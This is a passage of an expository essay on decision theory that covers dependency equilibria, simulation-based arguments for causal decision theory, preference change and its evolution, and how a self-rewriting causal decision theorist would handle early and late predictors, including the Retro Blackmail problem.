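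Spohn (2007) drops this assumption in *Dependency Equilibria*. A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to each combination of the players' acts so that every act a player might choose has the highest expected payoff for her, given that she chooses it.

Take the payoffs used before (3, 2, 1 and 0). Let c be the probability that he cooperates given that she does, and d the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. She expects 2c if she cooperates and 1 + 2d if she defects. If she might do either, the two must be equal, which means

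c − d = 1/2.

Suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Then c is 3/4 and d is 1/4. Each player expects 1.5 from either act, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

If she is certain to cooperate, d is undefined because she never defects. The definition therefore uses probabilities that approach certainty while still giving every act some chance. Mutual cooperation is then a dependency equilibrium as long as d approaches a value no higher than 1/2. According to Spohn's longer 2003 paper, *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, it is the best of these equilibria for the players.

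Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal 2022) explains that Nash equilibria are special cases of dependency equilibria in which the players' choices are independent. So the concept allows rational players to cooperate without giving them a reason to expect cooperation. To cooperate, they need to believe that their choices are strongly correlated, and two strangers may have no grounds for believing this.

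A causal decision theorist will also ask how the correlation arises. Two friends who have discussed the game for an hour may have influenced each other's decisions, so it is reasonable to posit a correlation even though neither act causes the other. But once they have stopped talking, CDT still recommends that each defect.

Cooperation is harder still to justify when two programs have the same source code. MacDermott and colleagues treat the code as the common cause of both programs' policies. Physically changing one program's policy would leave its twin's unchanged, so adding a policy node doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate. The agent would need to treat its twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, as an FDT agent does.

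### Which theory should a policy-maker promote?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a model that includes the agent's decision theory as a node, and CDT's advice doesn't change. This suggests that leaving out the node isn't CDT's only fault. In the model, an arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor may notice things that her theory affects, such as her eye movements or brain activity. Other arrows show that her theory and beliefs influence her act, and that background factors such as age and education can influence her theory, beliefs and act, as well as the prediction.

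Her payoff is

U = xA + z(1 − Y).

Here x is the small sum and z is the large one. A is 1 if the agent two-boxes and 0 if she one-boxes, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to two-box and 0 otherwise. A CDT agent considers what would happen if something outside the model set A to 0 or to 1. Neither intervention affects Y, so two-boxing is worth x more than one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing even when the agent knows that her own decision theory influenced the prediction.

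Sjölander then takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a particular decision theory, perhaps through education. This intervention changes the decision theory itself, so it can affect Y. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Making everyone follow CDT gains each person x, because they now take both boxes, and costs them zΔ on average, because the predictor leaves more boxes empty. CDT therefore gives better results when

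Δ < x/z.

With the usual Newcomb payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, CDT leaves people richer on average than EDT only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor perfectly tracks changes in decision theory, Δ is 1 and EDT leaves people $999,000 richer on average.

Suppose the predictor looks only at age and education, and is right 90 per cent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT recommends one-boxing because of this correlation. But teaching everyone EDT would not change their age or past education, so the predictor would fill the same boxes as before, and everyone would get $1,000 less than if they had two-boxed. Δ is therefore 0, and CDT is the better theory to teach.

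These results assume that the agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theories use, and that acts and predictions are correlated strongly enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. They also assume that if two theories always recommend the same act, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing from followers of either.

The comparison covers only theories that tell everyone to do the same thing. Sjölander notes that a theory that tells people to randomise could do better. If the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p² from people who two-box with probability p, the best value of p is 0.0005, but this earns only 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

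A policy-maker decides which theory to teach a population, while an agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act and can't change the theory she followed when the predictor read her. Sjölander acknowledges that his measure reflects the policy-maker's point of view. He replies that critics need to state their own measure, because without one the claim that a theory does better is little more than an opinion. A causal decision theorist could answer that her measure is the effect of the act on the agent's payoff. Sjölander would object that this compares acts, while he wants to compare decision theories.

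### Could you be the prediction?

Another argument keeps CDT's rule but changes what the agent believes about her situation. Suppose the predictor works by simulating her, and the simulated agent has exactly the same experiences as the real one. When she sees the boxes, she can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice will cause him to fill it or leave it empty.

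Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the case in which she thinks each possibility equally likely. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real, so its advantage is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. It does so whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1/1001. (This assumes that a simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets.)

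The simulation argument gives CDT a better answer to the objection about timing. Cooper and colleagues point out that in theories like Spohn's, the agent influences both the act and the prediction. In the simulation argument, she influences only one and doesn't know which. If she learned that she was real, she would know that the prediction was already fixed, and CDT would recommend two-boxing.

A less accurate predictor makes it harder to settle how likely she is to be a simulation. Suppose he tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he simulates her and follows the simulation's choice. If it lands heads, he decides at random whether to fill the box. He is right 75 per cent of the time, so before the prediction one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. One view, halfing, keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the real agent and the simulation,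 so she has a 1/4 chance of being simulated. Another, thirding, weights each position by the average number of agents in it, which makes the chance 1/3. Philosophers have the same dispute about Sleeping Beauty, a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

Both views favour one-boxing here, but they can disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the other player simulates the agent with probability 0.6 and copies what the simulation does, and otherwise tosses a coin. His move then matches hers 80 per cent of the time, so a disposition to cooperate has an expected payoff of 1.6 and a disposition to defect 1.4. Cooperating raises her payoff by 2 if she is the simulation, because it makes him cooperate, but lowers it by 1 if she is real.

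| View | Chance that she is the simulation | Gain from cooperating | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 | Defect |
| Thirding | 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 | 0.375 × 2 − 0.625 × 1 = 0.125 | Cooperate |

Only thirding leads CDT to the best policy ex ante. Cooper and colleagues build on a proof that, when everyone who matters is a copy of the agent, CDT with thirding always permits the best policy. A policy is permitted if an agent who expects to follow it would not gain by choosing differently on a single occasion.

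CDT may permit bad policies too. In one example, a woman plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who reasons much as she does, but the twin has to choose twice and forgets the first choice. The woman's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT also permits her always to defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst possible policy. This worst policy passes because the test covers only small changes to a policy, and where the expected payoff is lowest, a small change makes almost no difference to it.

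### Where the simulation argument fails

The method works only if the prediction changes smoothly with the agent's policy. A predictor who fills the box only if the agent is at least 90 per cent likely to one-box breaks this condition, because his behaviour jumps at that point. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to who and where the agent is will always let CDT permit the best policy. They also show that the method requires the agent and her copies to randomise independently each time they choose.

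Many predictors don't simulate anyone, so the agent also needs a reason to think she might be the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether she identifies with something could depend only on how it behaves. If the prediction is certain to match her choice, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself. They develop this into a rule for assigning probabilities that doesn't require a simulation and gives more weight to predictions that respond more strongly to her policy.

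A causal decision theorist can object that this derives the beliefs from the desired act. Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they judge policies by EDT's standard. If the predictor used a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth, one-boxing is still best by EDT's standard, but CDT would recommend two-boxing at any time after her birth, since nothing she does can change the sample.

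The argument is least convincing for the hitchhiker. It gives her a reason to pay only if she might be the driver's impression of her, which he forms from her face and voice. She can rule that out unless the impression is itself conscious.

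## Would changing your preferences be enough?

A hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than cheat the driver will pay him when she reaches town. Given this preference, CDT recommends paying, and she can sincerely promise to pay while she is still in the desert, without a binding device or a special causal model. An agent who lacks this preference might therefore try to acquire it.

Schwarz defends a version of this approach in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that selfish people who follow CDT can do badly when others foresee what they will do, and that such situations have arguably come up a lot in human evolution. But evolution could have dealt with them by changing what people want, leaving their decision rule alone. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows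 CDT and cares what happens to others. (He adds that a vengeful streak would protect such an agent from blackmail.)

### How much would you have to care?

Suppose an agent's utility is her own payoff plus k times the other player's, so that k measures how much she cares about him. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, her utilities become:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
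| She cooperates | 2 + 2k | 3k |
| She defects | 3 | 1 + k |

By cooperating she gives up 1 and he gains 2, whichever move he makes. Cooperating is therefore better for her in both columns when 2k is greater than 1, which means

k > 1/2.

If k is 0.6 and he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3.2 to her and defecting is worth 3. If he defects, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.6. CDT now recommends cooperating, even if nobody can predict what she will do.

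The threshold varies from case to case. In Schwarz's example, Twinky and her clone are under arrest. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz says that silence is the dominant choice if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, but it is only weakly dominant. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence saves them eight years in total, but if the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever Twinky does. If she cared even slightly less about the clone, she would confess whenever she expected the clone to confess.

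The hitchhiker would have to care even more about the driver. Paying just moves $1,000 from her to the driver, so if a dollar is worth the same to both of them, she prefers to pay only if k is above 1. Someone with a k of 0.6 would cooperate in the dilemma but still cheat the driver. A wish to keep her word would help the hitchhiker more than general kindness, provided that wish outweighed the $1,000.

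Altruism also makes an agent easy to exploit. If k is above 1/2 and her partner is selfish, she gets 0 and he gets 3. With her new preferences, she prefers this to mutual defection, but if she adopted them to raise her own payoff, the change has failed. Suppose a share s of the population are altruists like her and the rest are selfish. An altruist averages 2s, while a selfish person averages 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, which is always 1 more. Making altruists visible to everyone doesn't help, because a selfish player who knows he has met one still gets 1 more by defecting.

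### Caring about your own kind

To gain from her new preference, the agent has to cooperate only with people who will cooperate in return. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) describes such a preference. The agent wants above all to cooperate with people who share it, and with anyone else she just wants the best result for herself.

Suppose she gets an extra satisfaction, b, from cooperating with someone who shares this preference. If such a partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + b to her and defecting is worth 3. If he defects, cooperating is worth b and defecting is worth 1. She should therefore cooperate in either case if b is greater than 1. With a selfish partner she gets no extra satisfaction, so she defects. In terms of the original payoffs, she gets 2 with partners who share her preference and 1 with selfish partners, so she never does worse than a selfish person would in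 her place.

Changing your preferences only works if the partners can tell what kind of person they are dealing with, and MacIntosh assumes that people's characters are transparent. An agent who can't tell has to treat everyone alike, so she will either cooperate with selfish people too or defect against people like herself.

MacIntosh makes the preference depend on what the partner wants, not on what the partner does, so that neither player has to wait for the other's decision. But a preference for cooperating with people who have that same preference refers to itself, so it is open to the circularity objection that Holly Smith raised against a similar proposal.

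One way round this is to change how much the agent values an outcome. Suppose she values mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2, and her other payoffs stay the same. If p is her probability that her partner will cooperate, CDT recommends cooperating when

4p > 3p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. This is exactly the rule that Gauthier's constrained maximizer follows in this game, so a CDT agent with the right preferences can behave just like one. She also inherits the constrained maximizer's problem with expectations. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, consider two people who have a preference like this and know it of each other. If both cooperate, neither has a reason to switch, but the same is true if both defect.

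### A preference or a mechanism?

MacIntosh arrived at his proposal by trying to make sense of Gauthier. Gauthier held that a rational choice satisfies the agent's present preferences as far as possible. He also held that constrained maximizers cooperate rationally and voluntarily, even though defecting would satisfy their preferences better. According to MacIntosh, whether these claims are compatible depends on what a disposition to cooperate is, and Gauthier's book supports two readings.

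On the first reading, the disposition is a mechanism, like a compulsion planted by a hypnotist, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Installing it may be rational, but the cooperation it causes is neither rational nor voluntary, and she would remove it if she could once it had won other people's cooperation. On the second reading, the disposition is a new set of preferences. The agent cooperates because, all things considered, she wants to, so her act is rational and voluntary, but she is no longer constraining herself. Gauthier has to give something up on either reading, and MacIntosh thinks it should be the idea of constraint.

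A causal decision theorist can accept every step of the second reading. Acquiring the new preference in the desert has the best expected effects by the hitchhiker's old preferences, and paying in town has the best effects by her new ones. She has no reason to get rid of the new preference when she arrives, because without it she would keep the money, which she no longer wants to do. The second reading therefore avoids Parfit's conclusion that she must make herself act irrationally, and it gives the driver less reason to fear that she will reconsider.

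The hitchhiker's new preference has to be strong enough to outweigh her desire to keep the money. If she gives herself only a mild wish to be honest and on balance still prefers to keep the money, then according to CDT, she should keep it.

The philosopher Peter Danielson questioned whether the two readings differ, since preferences and mechanisms both select actions regardless of why the agent has them. MacIntosh replied that an isolated urge to cooperate, at odds with everything else the agent wants, compels her, but that she is only doing as she pleases if the urge is part of what she wants on balance.

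### Which preferences would evolution favour?

Economists work out which preferences leave people better off by distinguishing what a person wants from her material payoff, such as money or offspring. People try to get what they want, but the preferences that spread are those that bring higher material payoffs. According to Alger and Weibull, Güth and Yaari (1992) were particularly influential in developing this approach. They used a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different preferences would do worse than everyone else. Güth and Kliemt later showed that trustworthiness can also be stable if others can observe it.

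In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied how the results depend on what people can observe. They call an outcome efficient if the players could not do better by all using some other strategy. A strict equilibrium is one in which any player who switched alone would do worse.

| How often people observe each other's preferences | What can be stable | Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
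|---|---|---|
| Always | Only efficient outcomes | Unstable |
| Never | Only Nash equilibria, including every strict one | Stable |
| Almost always or almost never | Much the same as above if nobody randomises, but an inefficient strict equilibrium may be unstable if there is any chance of observation | May be unstable even if observation is rare |

The last row is surprising, but a simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose each player has a probability q of seeing what kind of person her partner is, independently of whether he sees what kind she is. Otherwise she sees nothing, and she never gets it wrong. People with MacIntosh's preference cooperate when they see one of their own kind and defect otherwise. When two of them meet, both cooperate with probability q², and each gets 2. Sometimes only one sees the other, and they then get 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. If neither sees the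 other, both get 1. Their average payoff is

2q² + 1.5 × 2q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q.

Conditional cooperators get 1 from selfish people, who get 1 from everybody. So even rare conditional cooperators do better on average than selfish people, as long as q is above 0 and the cooperators sometimes meet each other. In Gauthier's calculation, rare cooperators did worse because they sometimes mistook a selfish person for a fellow cooperator. It therefore matters much more that selfish people can't pass for cooperators than that cooperators always recognise each other. This is why emotions that are hard to fake would be useful.

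If nobody can observe preferences, the population is large and people meet at random, Alger and Weibull find that material self-interest is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. This can change if people with a rare preference tend to meet each other, perhaps because children settle near their parents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional altruists then do better than selfish people if they are more than 50 percentage points likelier than selfish people to meet an altruist. But even if altruism spreads by evolution in this way, a selfish CDT agent has no reason to become an altruist, because changing her preferences wouldn't make her neighbours altruists.

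There are games in which unconditional altruism pays. Alger and Weibull discuss a model by Bester and Güth in which two people each choose how much to contribute. If one contributes x and the other y, the first gets

(b − x)x + cxy.

When c is positive, each person's contribution makes the other's more productive. Suppose b is 4 and c is 0.5. Two selfish people each contribute about 2.67 and get about 7.11. If one of them is known to have a k of 0.25, she contributes about 2.85, he responds by raising his to about 2.71, and she gets about 7.14. Her altruism benefits her because he can see it and has a selfish reason to respond. In this model the stable value of k is c/2, so evolution favours spite when c is negative.

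Aggressive preferences can also help if other people know about them. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people each either fight or back down. If both fight, each gets −1. If both back down, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone known to prefer fighting gets 4 against a selfish opponent, who backs down, while two selfish people who meet average 2/3 each. Fighters do better than selfish people until they make up 10/13 of the population, when both groups average only about 0.15. Güth (1995) argues in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* that a desire to return harm can be advantageous too, even though retaliating cannot undo the damage.

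These are instances of a general result from *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel 2007). In almost every game, a player benefits from having preferences that differ in some way from her actual payoffs, because the difference changes how her opponents play. An agent who asks only which preferences would give her the highest payoff might therefore find that she ought to become kind for one game and spiteful for another.

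*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a more recent paper, argues that whether people evolve preferences or just fixed habits of cooperating or defecting depends on how many different games they play. In a single game, a fixed habit wins because it takes less thought. Across many games, a person would need a separate habit for each, and caring about others can be a simpler way to get good results. This supports Schwarz's suggestion that concern for others could have evolved as a general remedy, although it would not be the best preference for every game.

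### What do other people respond to?

One reply to Soares's claim that everyday life is full of Newcomb problems is that people mostly respond to each other's values:

```
her values → what she says → how others see her
her values → what she does
```

If trust works this way, people would trust a CDT agent who came to care about honesty, but not one who only adopted a new decision rule. A CDT agent who can modify herself should therefore change her values and keep her decision rule.

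She could instead try to hide her values by watching what she says. But constantly keeping up an act is tiring, and lying consistently is hard. The best way to seem honest might be to imagine how an honest person would think, and if she did this for long enough, she might become honest.

The reply is right about people who respond only to an agent's values. But the hitchhiker's driver wants to know what she will do, so a new decision rule would also reassure him if he could see that she had adopted it. Soares agrees that people often avoid trouble because they value honour and fairness, which changes the payoffs of the games they play.

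### Could you change, and would you want to?

Few people can start caring about something just because it would be useful. Gauthier thought that people can revise their preferences by reflecting on them, and that a just society should raise its children to enjoy cooperating. MacIntosh allows that some people may lack the capacity to care about fairness, however good their reasons for wanting to. The most they could do is install a mechanism that made them cooperate against their will. Even people who have the capacity may need years to develop it, but the hitchhiker would have to change before the driver decides whether to help him.

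Under CDT, she should also judge the change by her present preferences, counting everything the new preferences would lead her to do later. If the driver is right 99 times in 100, a disposition to pay is worth so much to her that she should be willing to become honest even if honesty cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars over the rest of her life.

With smaller stakes, the side effects matter more. Suppose the only conscience an agent can acquire would make her cooperate with everyone. She gets 2 instead of 1 with each partner who would cooperate only if he saw that she had it. She loses 1 with each partner whose move doesn't depend on her character, whether he cooperates or defects. By her present selfish standard, the conscience is worth having only if more than half of her partners are of the first kind.

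Someone whose present preferences aren't selfish may have other reasons to refuse to change them. A kind person might do well in some negotiations if she became spiteful, but she would foresee the harm she would then do, and under CDT that harm counts against the change.

### Why an altruist still takes both boxes

Schwarz says that his CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Concern for others makes no difference there, because leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't help anyone. Even someone who planned to give all her winnings to charity would take both boxes, since the charity would then get $1,000 more. (If the money she left behind went back to the predictor, she might leave it for his sake, but if a dollar was worth as much to him as to her, she would have to care more about him than about herself.)

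Schwarz isn't troubled by this, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. Soares thinks they are common, but many of his everyday examples are about trust, where the agent's choice usually affects someone she could care about.

A CDT agent could also acquire a preference for one-boxing for its own sake. If she came to value leaving the $1,000 behind at more than $1,000, CDT would recommend leaving it, and if she changed before the predictor read her, she would probably find the million. Soares calls this kind of solution an unsatisfactory hack, since one can make CDT recommend any act by attaching enough utility to it. The objection is less serious if the agent knows in advance what the predictor will reward, since she can then use CDT to choose which preference to acquire. But a preference for leaving boxes behind would be useless with a predictor who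 rewarded something else. To be ready for any predictor, she would have to want, in every situation, to do whatever it would have been best for others to expect of her. That would be very much like following a different decision rule.

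## What decision rule would a causal decision theorist write for herself?

An agent could replace her decision rule altogether instead of acquiring a new preference for each kind of predictor. Suppose that at 7 a.m. she can swap it for any other rule, which she will follow from then on. She is still a causal decision theorist when she chooses, so she picks the rule whose adoption has the best expected effects. This successor rule is often called "Son of CDT".

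Few people could replace their own decision rule, and most writers on the question imagine an artificial agent that can edit its own code. Soares and Fallenstein raise the question in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) because programmers might hope to skip decision theory and let an intelligent system correct its own rule. They argue that a system following CDT would make some corrections and resist others.

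### One predictor before the rewrite and one after

Two predictors will each offer the agent Newcomb's boxes at nine. One scanned her brain at six, and the other will scan it at eight. Each is right 99 times in 100, and the six o'clock predictor took into account any change she might make to herself at seven.

The eight o'clock predictor will find whatever rule she has just written, so writing it is like binding herself before the prediction. She can expect $990,000 with a one-boxing rule and $11,000 with a two-boxing rule, so CDT recommends writing the one-boxing rule.

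The six o'clock predictor already has all the information he will use, so nothing she writes can change whether he fills the box. She therefore writes a rule to take both of his boxes, which gets her the extra $1,000. He has probably foreseen this and left the box empty, in which case she leaves with only $1,000.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on an explanatory website, gives the usual general answer. The successor follows logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, for correlations that arise after the rewrite, and CDT for those that arose before it.

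| Case | Others read or copy her after the rewrite | Others read or copy her before the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | She one-boxes and can expect 990,000 | She two-boxes and can expect 11,000 |
| Hitchhiker | She pays and can expect 989,010 | She keeps the money and can expect 10,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy | She cooperates and gets 2 | She defects and gets 1 |

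In the right-hand column for the hitchhiker case, the driver might be judging her from an old recording of her face. A copy of her made at six can also rewrite itself at seven. It reasons as she does and writes the same rule, so the two defect against each other.

Whether others count as early or late depends on when they got their information, even if they act on it much later. A predictor who fills the box at ten using a six o'clock scan still counts as early. If the agent can't find out when a predictor scanned her, her new rule should tell her to one-box unless a late scan is very unlikely. If the scan was late, a one-boxing rule makes the box 98 percentage points more likely to be full, which is worth $980,000. One-boxing gives up $1,000, so it is better if the chance of a late scan is above 1 in 980.

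### Why the dividing line stays at seven

Soares and Fallenstein describe the successor as always doing whatever causal reasoning at the moment of the rewrite would have selected as best. Suppose the eight o'clock predictor uses transparent boxes and she can see the million. Taking the extra $1,000 has better effects at nine, but she leaves it because, at seven, a rule that would leave it had better effects than a rule that would take it. Like Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the successor rule ranks whole strategies in advance, but it ranks them from seven o'clock rather than from the very beginning.

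An agent who went on following CDT would keep changing her mind. Suppose someone is about to copy her, and she will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that she write herself a cooperative rule, because she will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If she misses this chance and gets another one after the copying, CDT recommends leaving her rule alone, even though she wants the same things as before, because rewriting it can no longer affect the copy's rule.

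Arbital has an example in which such changes of mind waste money. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000. Once the boxes are in front of her, she would pay another $100 to make him go away.

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment of the rewrite has "magical significance" for the successor and for any agents it later creates. An agent that the successor writes at noon will still treat seven o'clock as the dividing line. As judged at seven, moving the line to noon would lose the gains from everyone who scans her between seven and noon. Moving it back to five would give up $1,000 with every predictor who scanned her between five and seven, for no benefit.

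A CDT agent who can rewrite her rule should therefore do it at once. If she waits until noon, she will two-box with any predictor who scans her that morning, which costs her an average of $979,000 each time.

### How close is this to FDT?

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how FDT treats predictors by comparing an accurate predictor to a second calculator. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. When an FDT agent imagines her procedure recommending one-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor has reached the same result, however long ago he did so. The lesion in the smoking case doesn't calculate anything about her, so she treats it as fixed and smokes.

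A CDT agent draws the same distinction if she can commit herself early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her a binding commitment to take one box, made before the prediction, and another to give up smoking, made before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second, which would do nothing for her health.

This is also why she wouldn't write EDT into her successor. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a wealthy artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he expects the agent to pay, or there is one and he expects it to refuse. His letter explains all this. Under EDT the agent should pay, because paying would be evidence that there is no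 scandal.

If an agent's rule is to pay, the researcher asks it for money whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average. An agent whose rule is to refuse loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million on average. A CDT agent who can rewrite its rule before the researcher reads it will therefore choose a rule of refusing, as FDT also recommends.

FDT still has a serious gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. A CDT agent can choose a successor rule without solving this problem, because at seven o'clock she only has to compare the effects of installing different rules, and installing a rule is an ordinary event.

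### Retro Blackmail

With an early predictor, the successor merely misses a prize. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, someone could also use old information to take money from the successor.

In the simpler problem they build on, the agent is a wealthy artificial trader, and a researcher can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code. He has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he has released it, the agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus.

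If the agent can rewrite itself before he gets its code, CDT recommends a rule of refusing to pay, and he then leaves the agent alone. This advice doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose he always releases the virus against agents that would pay, and mistakenly releases it against a share e of those that would refuse. Refusing costs 150e million dollars on average and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is better if e is below two thirds.

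In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows it can, and allows for this in his prediction. If the original code would lead the agent to install a rule of refusing, he will work that out and do nothing.

CDT nevertheless tells the agent not to install the rule. The researcher is working from the original code, and a rewrite now can't change what that code would lead the agent to do. The agent's losses are therefore:

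| | The researcher predicts refusal | The researcher predicts payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the refusing rule | 0 | $150 million |
| The agent does not install it | 0 | $100 million |

If the agent assigns probability c to the researcher predicting that it will pay, then installing the rule costs it $50c million on average and gains it nothing, so it declines. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. An agent whose original code led it to install the rule would have lost nothing.

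Soares and Fallenstein add that the CDT agent might even pay someone not to install the protective rule. If it is certain that the researcher predicts payment, it would pay as much as $49 million, because $49 million plus the ransom is still less than $150 million. If it thinks the chance of this is one half, it would pay at most just under $25 million.

The agent would also decline if it could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained the code. He will read the original version, and a rewrite doesn't change any stored copy of it. CDT would recommend more ordinary precautions, such as deleting the old copies. If the agent could show him its new code before he decided, CDT would also recommend installing the refusing rule, because his decision would then depend on the rewrite.

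### A defect, or bad timing?

Soares and Fallenstein think the case shows that CDT is defective. Arntzenius and colleagues excused Eve on the grounds that she was rational but couldn't bind herself. That excuse isn't available here, because the agent understands its situation and can rewrite itself before the researcher acts. Soares and Fallenstein would prefer an agent that expected the researcher's model of it to weigh the same considerations and reach the same conclusion. Such an agent would install the rule and expect the researcher to leave it alone.

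A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent is right to decline, because installing the rule never saves it any money, whatever the researcher predicts. Only the programmer who wrote the original code could have prevented the blackmail, and a programmer following CDT would have made the agent refuse. Soares and Fallenstein accept a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone following CDT would not build a CDT agent to play against its own copy. On this view, the agent's problem is that it started out as the wrong type, like someone whose predictor acted before she was born.

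The philosopher James Joyce makes a point like Chappell's, that a two-boxer can envy a one-boxer's type without approving of her choice. In his example, which Arbital quotes, Rachel takes the $1,000 because she can do nothing now to change her type. The Arbital article replies that Rachel is deciding at that moment what type to be.

If Rachel could rewrite her rule, both sides would be partly right. CDT would tell her to change her type from now on, but she couldn't cause herself to have been a different type last Friday, when the psychologist made his prediction. The Arbital article cites Gary Drescher's argument that people control some facts about the past without causing them. On his view, by raising your hand today, you make it true that the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that raising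 your hand affected anything a billion years ago.

Two of the four outcomes in the table above can never happen if the researcher is a perfect predictor. An agent that installs the refusing rule never faces the virus, so it cannot suffer the $150 million loss that leads a CDT agent to decline the rule. Critics of CDT find it absurd to turn down protection to avoid an impossible loss. The causal decision theorist replies that the comparison isolates the effect of the rewrite itself, and that if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, agents that refuse do sometimes lose the $150 million.

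Timing explains why the agent declines, since only an earlier choice could have influenced the original code. But the successor treats the six o'clock and eight o'clock predictors differently even though they are equally accurate, because the date of a scan needn't affect what a predictor knows. Retro Blackmail therefore undermines the hope that CDT's faults don't matter because an intelligent agent would correct them all. It doesn't settle whether declining is irrational, because the two sides disagree about whether the agent should count a benefit that its choice doesn't cause.

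The Arbital article also argues that FDT is simpler. A causal decision theorist needs one theory of rational choice and another of the rule she would like her future self to follow, while FDT gives the same answer to both questions. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an FDT agent would never want to change its rule, at least in problems they consider fair. But the article admits that it isn't enough for a rule to be one its followers would choose. An agent following alphabetical decision theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, would choose that theory over both causal and logical decision theory.

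### Would she hand over to FDT completely?

One might object that a CDT agent cares about results and an FDT successor would get better ones. FDT agents usually find full boxes even when the predictor scanned the agents long ago, so perhaps the CDT agent should write FDT without any exception for early predictors.

A causal decision theorist shouldn't hand over to FDT if she evaluates the choice by CDT. Agents who hand over tend to be the ones for whom early predictors have filled the box, but handing over doesn't cause the box to be filled, and it means leaving $1,000 behind each time she meets such a predictor. The exception for early predictors therefore has some value to her as long as she might meet one.

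That value can be small. If she thinks she has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting an early Newcomb predictor, and will meet at most one, the exception is worth only $10 to her. If it would cost more than that to program, she should write plain FDT. A 1 in 100 chance that a retro-blackmailer will release his virus against her makes the exception worth $500,000. If she is sure that no earlier reading or resemblance will matter, the two rules lead to the same acts and CDT permits either.

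An earlier resemblance can matter even if nobody is trying to predict her. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know that they reason alike will vote. Suppose instead that ten CDT agents each rewrite their rules in private at seven. None of them can influence what the others write, so none has a reason to write a rule that votes unless she already expects the other nine to do so. They may end up with identical rules and all stay at home. (This could change if they were able to read one another's rules.)

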